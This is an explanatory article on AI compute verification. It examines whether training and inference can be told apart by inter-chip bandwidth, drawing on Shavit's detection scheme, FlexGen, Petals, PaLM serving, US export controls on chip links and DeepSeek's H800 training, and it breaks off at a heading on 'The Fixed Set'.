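# The assumption in early AI compute-verification proposals that inference needs little bandwidth between chips

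## What data do chips exchange when a model is trained and when it is served?

AI compute verification is the study of how an outside party, such as a foreign government or a regulator, could check what a developer does with its AI chips. An AI chip is a data-center accelerator, such as an Nvidia H100 or a Google TPU, that trains or runs AI models. Verifiers need to distinguish these two uses because an agreement might forbid new large training runs while still letting companies serve the models they already have. Between 2022 and 2024, several proposals for enforcing such a rule relied on a difference in network traffic. Training a large model requires fast links among thousands of chips. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, was thought to need only a few chips and slow links.

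Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could check the cables and switches between chips without access to the algorithms, weights or training data, which are a developer's most sensitive assets. These checks can distinguish training from inference only if the two produce different traffic at the point where the inspector measures it. During inference, traffic is now heavy within one running copy of a large model, as it is during training, but it is usually light between separate copies. This is because of what a model computes and how engineers spread the computation over many chips.

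### Weights, tokens and gradients

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a stack of layers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are pieces of words that average about four characters in English. Each token has an identifier, its position in a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, an identifier takes 17 bits, a little over 2 bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, use 2 bytes as a reasonable figure after compression.

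In the forward pass, the model replaces each identifier with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer updates these numbers and passes the vector to the next layer. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vector's length, called the model's width, stays the same until the final layer converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Engineers call these intermediate vectors activations.

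Training adds a backward pass. The training program compares the model's predictions with the text that came next, then works from the last layer back to the first, computing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The result is the gradient, which has one number per weight and so is about as large as the model. The program uses the gradient to adjust the weights, then begins another step. A step usually covers between one million and ten million tokens, according to Avesani and colleagues. Inference stops after the forward pass, so it produces no gradient.

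Three sizes follow, and most of the arithmetic in the verification literature rests on them:

- gradient bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter
- activation bytes per token = model width × bytes per value
- token identifier = about 2 bytes

Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (*Apertus*, 2025), as does Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. At 2 bytes per value, a common format, its gradient takes up 140 GB, and the activation vector for one token takes up 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB. The token's identifier takes up 2 bytes. A token therefore requires about 8,000 times as much data between two layers as it does entering or leaving the model, and a single gradient is as large as the identifiers of 70 billion tokens.

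### How fast the links are

Bandwidth figures for interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, can differ in their units and in whether they count one direction or both. Network engineers usually count in bits per second (Gb/s, with a small b) and chip designers in bytes per second (GB/s). A byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gb/s network link moves 50 GB/s. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture* lists Nvidia's previous generation of chip-to-chip links at 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses 900 GB/s for the same links, counting one.

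Nvidia's current product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack-scale system of 72 chips with links fast enough for them to work on one model together. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported Vera Rubin's first $20 billion quarter in November. The first three rows below come from Nvidia's published specifications for the system, with the two-way figures halved. The last row uses 500 Mb/s, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the speed of a 5G phone. This is the slow end of the range, since data centers can lease far faster lines.

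| Link | What it connects | Speed in one direction | Time to move 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-package memory | A chip and its own 288 GB of memory | 19.2 TB/s | 7 milliseconds |
| NVLink | The 72 chips of one rack | 1.5 TB/s per chip | 0.09 seconds |
| Data-center network | Different racks | 0.225 TB/s per chip | 0.6 seconds |
| Slow internet link | Different sites | 0.06 GB/s in total | 37 minutes |

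Many clusters still use older equipment. Each server in the cluster used for *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, has eight Nvidia H200 chips and eight 400 Gb/s network links. That gives each chip 50 GB/s, so transferring the 140 GB takes 2.8 seconds. Google uses fast links to connect far larger groups of chips, called pods. A TPU v5p pod has up to 8,960 chips, each with only about 6.25 GB/s to the network outside the pod, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers. Some verification proposals use "pod" more narrowly, for a group whose links to everything else are deliberately slow.

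### Four ways to divide a model among chips

A large training run needs many chips, both to finish in a reasonable time and to have enough memory. The textbook estimates that training Llama 3 70B takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A single Rubin chip would need roughly 50 years to do them at its full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The weights, and the running averages that the usual training algorithm keeps for each weight, take 10 bytes per parameter, or 700 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, not counting activations. Engineers have four main ways of dividing the load. A model copy, which engineers call a "replica", is one complete instance of the model, spread over as many chips as it needs.

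**Data parallelism** splits the training text among copies of the model. Each copy holds all the weights and computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The copies then average their gradients so that they all apply the same correction. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a later family of models from the K2 team, describes this plain form, with one synchronization after each step. Each copy must send at least one full gradient and receive one full average.

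For the 70-billion-parameter example, that means 140 GB in each direction per step. The length of a step depends on the batch size and the cluster. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 750 tokens per second per chip on 256 servers with four chips each, or about 770,000 tokens per second for the whole cluster. If a batch contained four million tokens, a step would take a little over five seconds, and each copy would send and receive an average of about 27 GB per second. The chips can exchange much of this data while they are still computing other layers' gradients, so data parallelism tolerates some delay. Reducing the volume, however, requires the copies to synchronize less often or compress what they send. A popular variant saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip and collecting the rest just before use. According to the textbook, this raises the traffic per layer by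 half.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer across chips, with each chip holding a slice of every weight matrix. In every layer, the chips gather one another's activations before the calculation and combine their partial results after it. In the textbook's simplified layer, one token's forward pass requires the chips to exchange about 4 bytes times the model's width. For the example model this is 33 KB per layer and 2.6 MB over 80 layers, and the attention blocks, which the simplification leaves out, add more. Because each calculation must wait for these exchanges, engineers use the fastest links they have for tensor parallelism. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the Apertus team split each layer across four chips, the number in one of its servers. According to the textbook, communication starts to take longer than the arithmetic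 somewhere between 8 and 16 chips for most models.

**Pipeline parallelism** also divides the model, but between layers. With four stages, the first group of chips might hold layers 1 to 20, the second layers 21 to 40, and so on. Only the activations at each boundary are sent between stages, 16 KB per token in the example. In training, the gradients with respect to those activations, which are the same size, are sent back. This method demands the least of the network of the four, and according to the textbook it allows very large models to train over slow links. A copy of the model would have to process about 8.5 million tokens in one step before the activations crossing a single boundary added up to its 140 GB gradient, and whole batches, shared among all the copies, are often smaller than that. However, later stages sit idle while they wait for earlier ones. The K2-V2 team found that with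 enough memory and a small batch, training was faster without a pipeline.

**Expert parallelism** applies only to sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models. These contain many specialised blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Apertus is a dense model, so it uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for any one token, according to Zhao and colleagues at its Chinese developer, DeepSeek. Sparsity saves a lot of arithmetic, but it does not save memory in the same way when a model serves many users at once, because their tokens may between them use any of the experts.

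So engineers place different experts on different chips. At every sparse layer, each token's vector is sent to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results are sent back. Any chip may need to send data to any other, and the volume per token grows with the number of experts it visits. In DeepSeek-V3, each token visits nine experts, which requires about 190 KB of traffic per token per layer, counting both directions. According to the web note *expert parallelism*, training adds an equal volume for the backward pass. The note also says that DeepSeek limited each token's experts to four servers because the network between servers is slower than the links within them.

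Developers combine these methods. Apertus was trained with data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, plus a method that splits very long texts. K2-Horizon's training added expert parallelism, which K2-V2's had not needed.

### What happens during serving

A served model answers in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, much as they would in the forward pass of training, and their speed is limited by how much arithmetic they can do. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, running another forward pass through all the layers for each new token. Oakland University's lecture page *KV-Cache* describes decode as limited by memory speed, because the chips spend most of their time reading stored numbers and relatively little calculating with them.

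Part of what they read is the KV cache. When a model processes a token, its attention blocks compute vectors known as keys and values, which later tokens will consult. The chips store them so as not to compute them again. The size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where a head is one of the parallel units within an attention block and the 2 stands for one key and one value. Apertus 70B has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. Designs vary a good deal here: Zhao and colleagues list the same 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B, another dense model, but only 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache.

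Producing one token for one user with a dense model requires reading every weight from memory, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the maximum speed by dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that gives 14 tokens per second with the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, and about 137 with Rubin's. Operators get around this limit by serving many users in one batch, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user, and by dividing the weights among several chips, which can read their shares at the same time.

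Dividing a model's weights among chips through tensor parallelism creates traffic between them in serving too. A 70-billion-parameter model that would fit in the memory of one Rubin chip may still run on several for speed, and those chips then exchange megabytes of data for each token. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a study of how to arrange large-scale serving, compares tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism and chooses among them separately for prefill and for decode. All three still generate forward-pass traffic in serving, without the backward half that training adds.

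Data parallelism is the exception. An operator with many customers runs many copies of a model, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that neither the inputs nor the outputs of one copy depend on the others. The copies have no gradients to average, so they don't need to send each other anything. Each copy mainly exchanges text with the outside world. Even at 100,000 tokens per second, the example model would exchange 0.2 MB/s this way, while the same copy needed 27 GB/s in each direction during training.

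That figure applies only if the KV cache stays on the chips that computed it, and often it does not. Some operators run prefill and decode on different chips because prefill is heavy on arithmetic and decode is heavy on memory. Nvidia calls this arrangement disaggregated serving, and DeepSeek uses it in production. The cache then has to move from the prefill chips to the decode chips. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, *Framing LLM Inference* gives a cache size of 1.34 GB for a model with the same layers and heads as the example. The token identifiers of that prompt occupy 8 KB.

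## Why did early training-detection schemes assume that inference needs little bandwidth?

Whether a served model "needs little bandwidth" depends on which links one measures, those inside a copy of the model or those leading out of it. People who say it often also have in mind a small copy, on a handful of chips. It is easier to test as three claims:

- The size claim: one model copy fits on a few chips.
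- The internal claim: the chips inside one copy need only weak links to one another during inference.
- The external claim: separate copies exchange little data during inference, because only text goes in and out.

The claims about a copy's size, internal traffic and external traffic can each fail while the other two hold. The size claim fails if volunteers spread a model over 20 small graphics cards in different cities, with a few layers on each, and accept one token per second. The copy occupies many chips, but slow links are enough and only text enters or leaves. The internal claim fails if a company runs a 70-billion-parameter model on four chips in one server using tensor parallelism. The copy occupies few chips and only text enters or leaves, but the chips exchange megabytes for every token. The external claim fails if one single-chip copy of a model reads the prompts and another writes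 the answers. Neither copy has internal links, but the first must send the second its KV cache, which for a 70-billion-parameter model can exceed a gigabyte per prompt.

Different rules rely on different claims about inference. A limit on how many chips may connect to one another leaves inference unaffected only if a copy of the model fits on that few chips. A limit on the speed of every link doesn't harm inference if the chips running a copy exchange little data with one another, or if a copy fits on one chip. A limit on the links leading out of a group of chips leaves inference unaffected only if a copy fits inside the group and exchanges little data with anything outside it.

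### Catching a hidden training run

In March 2023, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed an early and detailed scheme for governments to check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The inspectors might work for a domestic regulator or a rival country. Shavit assumed that a developer would break the rules if it expected to get away with it.

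The scheme has three parts. On the chip, the manufacturer's firmware (low-level software) would interrupt the work at random moments and copy the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. It would also compute a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that does not reveal them) and save it for the inspectors. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew them could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

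In the data center, the developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the settings, the training data in order and intermediate versions of the weights. When inspectors found a hash of model weights on a chip, they would ask for the transcript of the run that had produced those weights. The two sides would then rerun short segments on a cluster that both trusted and check that the results roughly matched the transcript. Shavit left open the important problem of detecting forged transcripts, for which nobody had a proven method.

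For the last part, which covers the supply chain, governments would keep a register of who owned each chip, because a developer could defeat the other checks by training on chips that no inspector knew about. Shavit thought this was feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip, because a single snapshot from a forbidden run would expose it. Let H be the number of arithmetic operations in the run, a the number one chip performs in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips the developer owns. The run occupies at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip picked at random belongs to it with probability H/(aTC). If each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one during a monitoring period of Tₘ days is 1 − e^(−fTₘ). To catch the run with probability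 p, inspectors must sample s chips in each period, where

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ/T).

Training Chinchilla took 5.76 × 10²³ operations, about 6,700 days of work for one Nvidia H100 at its full rated speed. A developer with 100,000 H100s could finish it in 30 days using about 220 of them. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors who wanted a 90% chance of detection would have to check roughly 1,100 chips a month, or 13,300 a year. Larger runs are easier to find, and about 3,000 inspections a year would be enough for PaLM, a Google model that took over four times as much computation. Shavit also estimated that 232 inspectors could watch ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

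This arithmetic does not include network traffic, and the inspectors look at weights without measuring what passes between chips. Shavit wrote that there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing other work, such as climate modeling. For inference, Shavit suggested using the same snapshots to compare the weights in memory with those of a known model. The scheme therefore does not support the idea that inspectors can recognise training by its traffic.

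### Where link speed comes in

Link speed determines which chips the scheme counts. Shavit defined "ML chips" as specialised accelerators with high communication bandwidth between chips, such as Google's TPUs, Nvidia's A100 and H100, and AMD's MI250. Consumer GPUs, the graphics cards in gaming computers, fall outside the definition because their links are slower. An appendix lists the H100's link speed as 900 GB/s, about 14 times the 64 GB/s of the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card. Both figures count the two directions together. The US export controls of October 2022 had also used link speed as a criterion.

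Owners of consumer GPUs would therefore have nothing to register, log or show to an inspector. Shavit exempted them partly because the largest training runs effectively needed data-center chips, since training without them would be much less efficient. Enforcing rules on everyone's hardware would also mean surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

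Nobody monitors the exempt consumer cards or the hundreds of thousands of data-center chips that manufacturers had already sold, many of them without the necessary security features. A developer could train on these chips unobserved, so inspectors can be sure of catching only training runs that need more computing power than the chips could usefully supply together.

In a passage on the scheme's limitations, Shavit warns that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights without detection and run it on consumer GPUs, because inference "requires far lower inter-chip communication bandwidth". The main text states the assumption only in this parenthetical remark, which compares inference with training and gives no number. The remark comes closest to the internal claim, but it does not specify how weak the links between chips may be or how many chips a copy needs, and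 it does not address traffic between copies.

The assumption was also an admission that governments could not stop people from running a dangerous model once it existed, so Shavit concluded that they had to prevent its training. If inference did need fast links, the scheme would detect training just as well. A stolen model would be harder to run on unregistered hardware, and the exemption for gaming cards would be safer than Shavit feared.

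The appendix's reasons why training needs fast links don't show that inference needs little bandwidth. Shavit named tensor parallelism and data parallelism as the methods that depend most on the extra bandwidth. The traffic from data parallelism stops when training ends, but operators also use tensor parallelism to serve models. The remark about inference could still be true for small models, or for users who can tolerate slow responses.

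Shavit was less sure that large-scale training needs fast links between chips. Two recent studies had suggested that it could be done on consumer chips with slow links, though it would be substantially slower and more expensive. Later research on training with little communication has made that worry more serious. If such methods became practical, Shavit wrote, governments might have to look for data centers instead of chips, or regulate the high-capacity network switches that could join many slow-linked chips together. If they could find the consumer chips, they might also permanently attach a processor to each one to do the logging, which would largely undo the exemption for consumer chips.

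### A 175-billion-parameter model on one card

Shavit cited one source for running models on consumer GPUs, *FlexGen* (2023). In it, Sheng, Zheng and colleagues set out to run OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, on a single inexpensive GPU. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 325 GB, and they noted that it would normally need at least five A100s with 80 GB of memory each. They used one Nvidia T4 with 16 GB, in a computer with 208 GB of main memory.

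Their method, offloading, keeps the weights in main memory or on disk and loads them onto the GPU a layer or so at a time. Fetching a layer takes far longer than applying it to one prompt. Sheng and colleagues therefore applied each layer to a whole batch of prompts before fetching the next, and compressed the weights and the KV cache to 4 bits per value so everything fitted in main memory. With 144 prompts of 512 tokens each, the T4 generated 1.12 tokens per second, roughly 100 times the rate of earlier offloading software.

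That is the total for all 144 prompts. Each answer was 32 tokens long, perhaps two sentences, and the batch took 4,072 seconds, so a user would have waited 68 minutes. With only one prompt, the wait fell to 612 seconds, or about 19 seconds per token. Sheng and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off. They had in mind jobs such as testing models or extracting information from a company's documents, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

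The T4 is itself a data-center card, though a small one without fast links to other chips. The conference version of the paper adds a test on an RTX 3090, a gaming card. The model generated 1.11 tokens per second there for 24 prompts at a time, so each batch of answers took about 11 minutes.

The citation supports Shavit's point that someone with stolen weights and a gaming computer could run a model as large as GPT-3, though slowly. It also supports the size claim, since the copy used one chip, but it is no evidence for the claim about bandwidth between chips, because there were no links between chips to test. Offloading replaces traffic between chips with heavy traffic inside one computer, which makes it slow. Each time the batch advanced by one token, around 88 GB of compressed weights had to pass from main memory to the GPU.

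### A model spread over two continents

Better evidence for the internal claim already existed, although Shavit did not cite it. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) is a system that lets volunteers serve a large model together over the internet. Each volunteer's server holds several consecutive layers and passes its results to the next server, a form of pipeline parallelism.

Borzunov and colleagues tested their system with BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. The servers had a mix of gaming and workstation graphics cards and internet connections of 100 to 1,000 Mb/s. A single user got 0.83 tokens per second. By the team's calculation, offloading on one A100 could have delivered less than a quarter of that at best. They thought that about one token per second was enough for many interactive uses.

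They also varied the network under controlled conditions. A follow-up by Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), added more hardware and a second model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The figures below are tokens per second for each user, and the delay is the time for a signal to travel to another machine and back.

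| Model and hardware | 1 Gb/s, under 5 ms delay | 100 Mb/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mb/s, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, three T4s, one user | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| BLOOM, three A100s, one user | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| BLOOM, 12 small virtual servers, one user | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| BLOOM, ten RTX 3090s, ten users | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

For one user, a tenfold cut in bandwidth made almost no difference to speed. In a model of this size, a token's vector takes up 24 KiB, which the Petals software compresses to 12 KiB. Even a 100 Mb/s line carries that in about a millisecond. Network delay slows generation much more, because every token has to pass through every server before the next token can start. Raising the network delay added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and nearly a second with twelve. Replacing a few large chips with many small ones therefore slows generation,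 because each extra hop adds delay.

Borzunov and colleagues therefore found that, on cheap, scattered hardware, inference was harder to support than fine-tuning, a limited form of training in which most of the weights stay fixed. They called this result counter-intuitive. Suppose a text has t tokens and the model's layers are spread over n stages. In training, all the tokens move through the stages together, so the number of exchanges grows with n. In generation, the model must finish each token before starting the next, so the number grows with n × t. Inference can therefore need less bandwidth than training and still be more sensitive to a poor network.

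Bandwidth matters again when many tokens are sent at once. In a further test on the ten RTX 3090s, ten users each sent batches of 64 texts, each 128 tokens long, through the model in a single pass. Cutting bandwidth from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s reduced each user's rate from 131 tokens per second to 28. Reading a long prompt puts a similar load on the links. Sheng and colleagues, who set up their own Petals cluster for comparison, explained that the size of the activations grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 times as much data as a single new token.

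Another comparison from the 2023 follow-up supports the internal claim less than it first appears to. Three A100s in one server, connected by Nvidia's fast NVLink, generated 2.46 tokens per second for one user. Three A100s in separate servers, on an ordinary 1 Gb/s network, generated 1.71, only 30% fewer, even though the network was thousands of times slower. But both arrangements used a pipeline. When a pipeline serves a single user, only one chip works at a time, so very little data passes over NVLink. Borzunov and colleagues described the local figure as an upper bound for these GPUs, which is too strong because they did not test tensor parallelism, which would have made more use of the fast links.

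### What fast serving already required in 2022

Four months before Shavit's paper, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) described how engineers at Google served a large model quickly. They ran PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 TPU v4 chips, each with 32 GiB of memory and 270 GB/s of bandwidth to its neighbours. At one byte per weight, the weights alone would have filled about 16 chips, but the team used 64 to generate each token faster.

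The system handled 64 requests at once and produced a new token for each every 29 milliseconds. A chatbot could process a 64-token message and finish a 64-token reply, using 1,920 tokens of earlier conversation, in a total of 1.9 seconds. Pope and colleagues concluded that the shortest response times required 64 or more chips, "far beyond the traditional paradigm of single-server inference". Sheng and colleagues, whose paper Shavit relied on, cited this work in their introduction.

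Pope and colleagues also worked out how the traffic grows. Let B be the number of requests, L the number of tokens each contributes to a step (one, during generation), E the model's width and n the number of chips. The simplest way to split the large weight matrices gives a communication time per layer of

2BLE / bandwidth,

however many chips there are. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic and the reading of weights, but the communication stays the same and eventually dominates. If engineers split each matrix along both its rows and its columns, the time becomes

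8BLE / (√n × bandwidth).

This shrinks as n grows, but only by a factor of the square root of n. On PaLM, the network began to limit both layouts as the team added chips, despite its fast links.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of slower links. With 64 requests, 64 chips and a width of 16,384, as in one of Pope and colleagues' examples, and 2 bytes per value, each chip moves about 2.1 MB per layer, or nearly 250 MB for one step through PaLM's 118 layers. This takes about a millisecond at 270 GB/s. At the RTX 4090's 64 GB/s it would take four milliseconds, a modest addition to the 29 milliseconds. Over the 1 Gb/s network of the Petals tests it would take two seconds. The formula leaves out the fixed delay of each exchange, and this layout needs four sequential exchanges per layer. If each took 5 milliseconds, the delays would add more than two seconds to every token. The internal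 claim can therefore still hold if links within a machine or a rack are moderately slower, but for this way of serving it fails completely over an internet connection.

Nvidia's hardware showed signs of the same limit. Pope and colleagues compared their results with published figures for FasterTransformer, Nvidia's serving software at the time, on a model with 530 billion parameters. FasterTransformer reached at most 46% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed when the model was split across 16 A100s. It reached only 33% across 32, which they thought was probably due to communication between the chips. Their own system reached 44% on the same model with 64 TPUs, which they attributed to a better layout and the TPUs' larger network of fast links.

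Inference can use this many chips even when users don't need fast responses. In Pope and colleagues' example of high-volume, low-cost generation, PaLM again ran on 64 chips, now with 512 requests at once. A batch that large needs a lot of memory for the KV cache. The corresponding example for the smaller, 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM used eight chips.

The next table compares these results. Only the large differences are meaningful, because the models and chips vary and the figures from Sheng and colleagues include the time spent processing each prompt.

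| Test | Chips for one copy | Time per token for one user | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, OPT-175B, 1 prompt | 1 T4 | 19 s | 0.05 |
| Sheng and colleagues, OPT-175B, 144 prompts | 1 T4 | 127 s | 1.1 |
| Borzunov and colleagues, BLOOM over the internet, 1 user | 14 mixed cards | 1.2 s | 0.06 |
| Borzunov and colleagues, BLOOM, batch of 32 | 8 A100s | 0.3 s | 13 |
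| Pope and colleagues, PaLM 540B, batch of 64 | 64 TPU v4s | 0.03 s | 35 |
| Pope and colleagues, PaLM 540B, batch of 512 | 64 TPU v4s | 0.09 s | 85 |

PaLM was three times as large as the other two models, yet each of its users received tokens about 40 times as fast as the single user of the internet version of BLOOM. A 10,000-token answer would take more than three hours at BLOOM's 0.83 tokens per second, but less than five minutes at PaLM's 29 milliseconds per token.

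### Running a model at all, and running it well

By early 2023 there was good evidence that people could run a model of about 175 billion parameters on one small card, or on a dozen cards linked by ordinary internet connections. There was equally good evidence that anyone who wanted to serve the largest models quickly, or to many customers at a low cost per token, would use dozens of chips with fast links. These findings are compatible, but the phrase "inference needs little bandwidth" does not distinguish between running a large model at all and serving it quickly or to many customers at low cost.

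Shavit needed only the weaker finding, because the worry was that a criminal or a hostile government might obtain a dangerous model and use it out of sight of inspectors, and such a user may tolerate long waits. A group looking for flaws in someone else's software, for example, could leave the model running for weeks. Slowness still offers some protection, because a group that gets one token per second from a dozen cards can't do as much damage as one with a data center.

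An agreement that allows inference but restricts the links between chips requires that companies can keep serving millions of customers on the restricted hardware without a severe loss of speed or a large rise in cost. Neither FlexGen nor Petals came close to showing that they could. Shavit touched on this kind of restriction in a footnote, suggesting that governments might exempt chips for education and small-scale research from logging if the way they were wired together ruled out large-scale training. Shavit left others to work out how an inspector would confirm the wiring.

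Some work on verification from these years did not rely on a contrast with inference. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and undeclared data centers, from satellite images to whistleblowers. It mentions networks in only two places. An agreement might limit networking in data centers, and firmware in chips or network cards might send a report when more than a permitted number of chips connect to one another. A limit on connected chips would allow inference only if it were higher than the number of chips that run one copy of a model, but Wasil and colleagues propose no number and make no claim about how much bandwidth inference needs. They leave the detection of forbidden inference to future research and suggest only one approach, a licence built into the hardware that would recognise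 unauthorised code.

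## How did export rules and the Fixed Set use limits on links between chips?

By the time Shavit wrote, the US government was already using link speed to decide which chips companies could sell to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence for chips that met both of two conditions. The first was that the chip could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and every input and output except those to volatile memory, the chip's working memory. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that did 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scored exactly 4,800.

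The bureau wanted to restrict China's access to computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. In the rule's background, it described how advanced chips and supercomputers could serve those purposes, but it gave no separate reason for counting link speed. A likely reason is that supercomputers and large training runs both depend on many chips working together.

This rule was an export control, not a verification scheme. Exporters classified a chip before shipping it, using the highest figures its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, and nobody measured the traffic between chips afterwards. The bureau also wasn't trying to exempt inference. A year later, it wrote that China wanted such chips for both the "development and deployment" of AI models. The rule therefore didn't depend on any of the three claims about inference being true.

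### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by making a chip that failed one. Nvidia's A100 could exchange 600 GB/s over NVLink, and its successor, the H100, could exchange 900 GB/s. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had the same processing speed for AI work but only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The link figures in the table also include each chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the computer, which adds 64 or 128 GB/s. The scores are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

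| Chip | Processing score | Links, both directions | To China under the 2022 rule | To China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 GB/s | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 1,028 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 528 GB/s | No licence | Licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | about 5,300 | 64 GB/s | No licence | Advance notice |

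The H800 scored more than three times the processing threshold, but the export rule still did not cover it. The rule did not count traffic to memory, so the H800 kept memory as fast as the H100's, and memory speed usually limits decode. The rule also did not restrict how many of these chips a customer could buy or connect.

### Why the bureau dropped the link test

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), that it was revising the rule to remove "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. It cited public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The revised rule, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gives a more specific reason, which is that officials had learned that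 some chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the parameter that the bureau removed.

Under the revised rule, a score of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a data-center chip under control, however slow its links are. The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. The bureau explained that without this test, a buyer could get around the rule with a larger number of smaller chips that "if combined, would be equally powerful". The 2022 rule had let fast chips through if their links were slower. The new one assumes that buyers will manage to combine them. (Nvidia's next chip for China,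 the H20, accordingly gave up processing speed and kept its fast links.)

In one confusing passage of the document, the bureau told a commenter that it "retains this parameter", meaning the transfer rate. But the bureau's description of the revised entry lists only processing and density thresholds, which agrees with the press release.

The link test had been a convenient way to tell gaming cards from data-center chips, and Shavit had relied on it. The bureau replaced it with a test of whether the manufacturer had designed or marketed the chip for data centers. Exporters must now give notice before sending a few of the fastest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090, to China.

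Other US policy still used link speed as a criterion. In the same month, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting requirement for computing clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gb/s of networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Like the 2022 export rule, the order used fast links to identify powerful equipment, and a cluster that only served models could have met both criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

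### What DeepSeek did with slower links

The H800 became an unplanned test of how much limiting the links between chips hinders training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. According to the company's technical report of December 2024, the main training phase took 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 54 days on the whole cluster.

Zhao and colleagues explain that they avoided tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links, in training because the H800's reduced NVLink made it inefficient. They used a pipeline of 16 stages instead and spread the experts in each stage over 64 chips. They also overlapped communication with calculation to hide the time that data spent in transit. Communication took up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units during training. They still used tensor parallelism selectively for inference,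 to shorten response times.

DeepSeek's success shows that a capable team can train a leading model even when the bandwidth between chips inside a server is cut by a little over half. It doesn't show that the cut had no effect on training, because DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s for comparison. It is also weak evidence about a much stricter limit. The export rule slowed traffic within each server but left the network between servers at full speed. Each server had eight 400 Gb/s network links, one per chip, the same as the H200 servers in the K2-V2 cluster.

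A group of 256 such chips can send 12,800 GB/s into the network. US officials next suggested a limit of 1 GB/s for a whole group of that size.

### The Fixed Set

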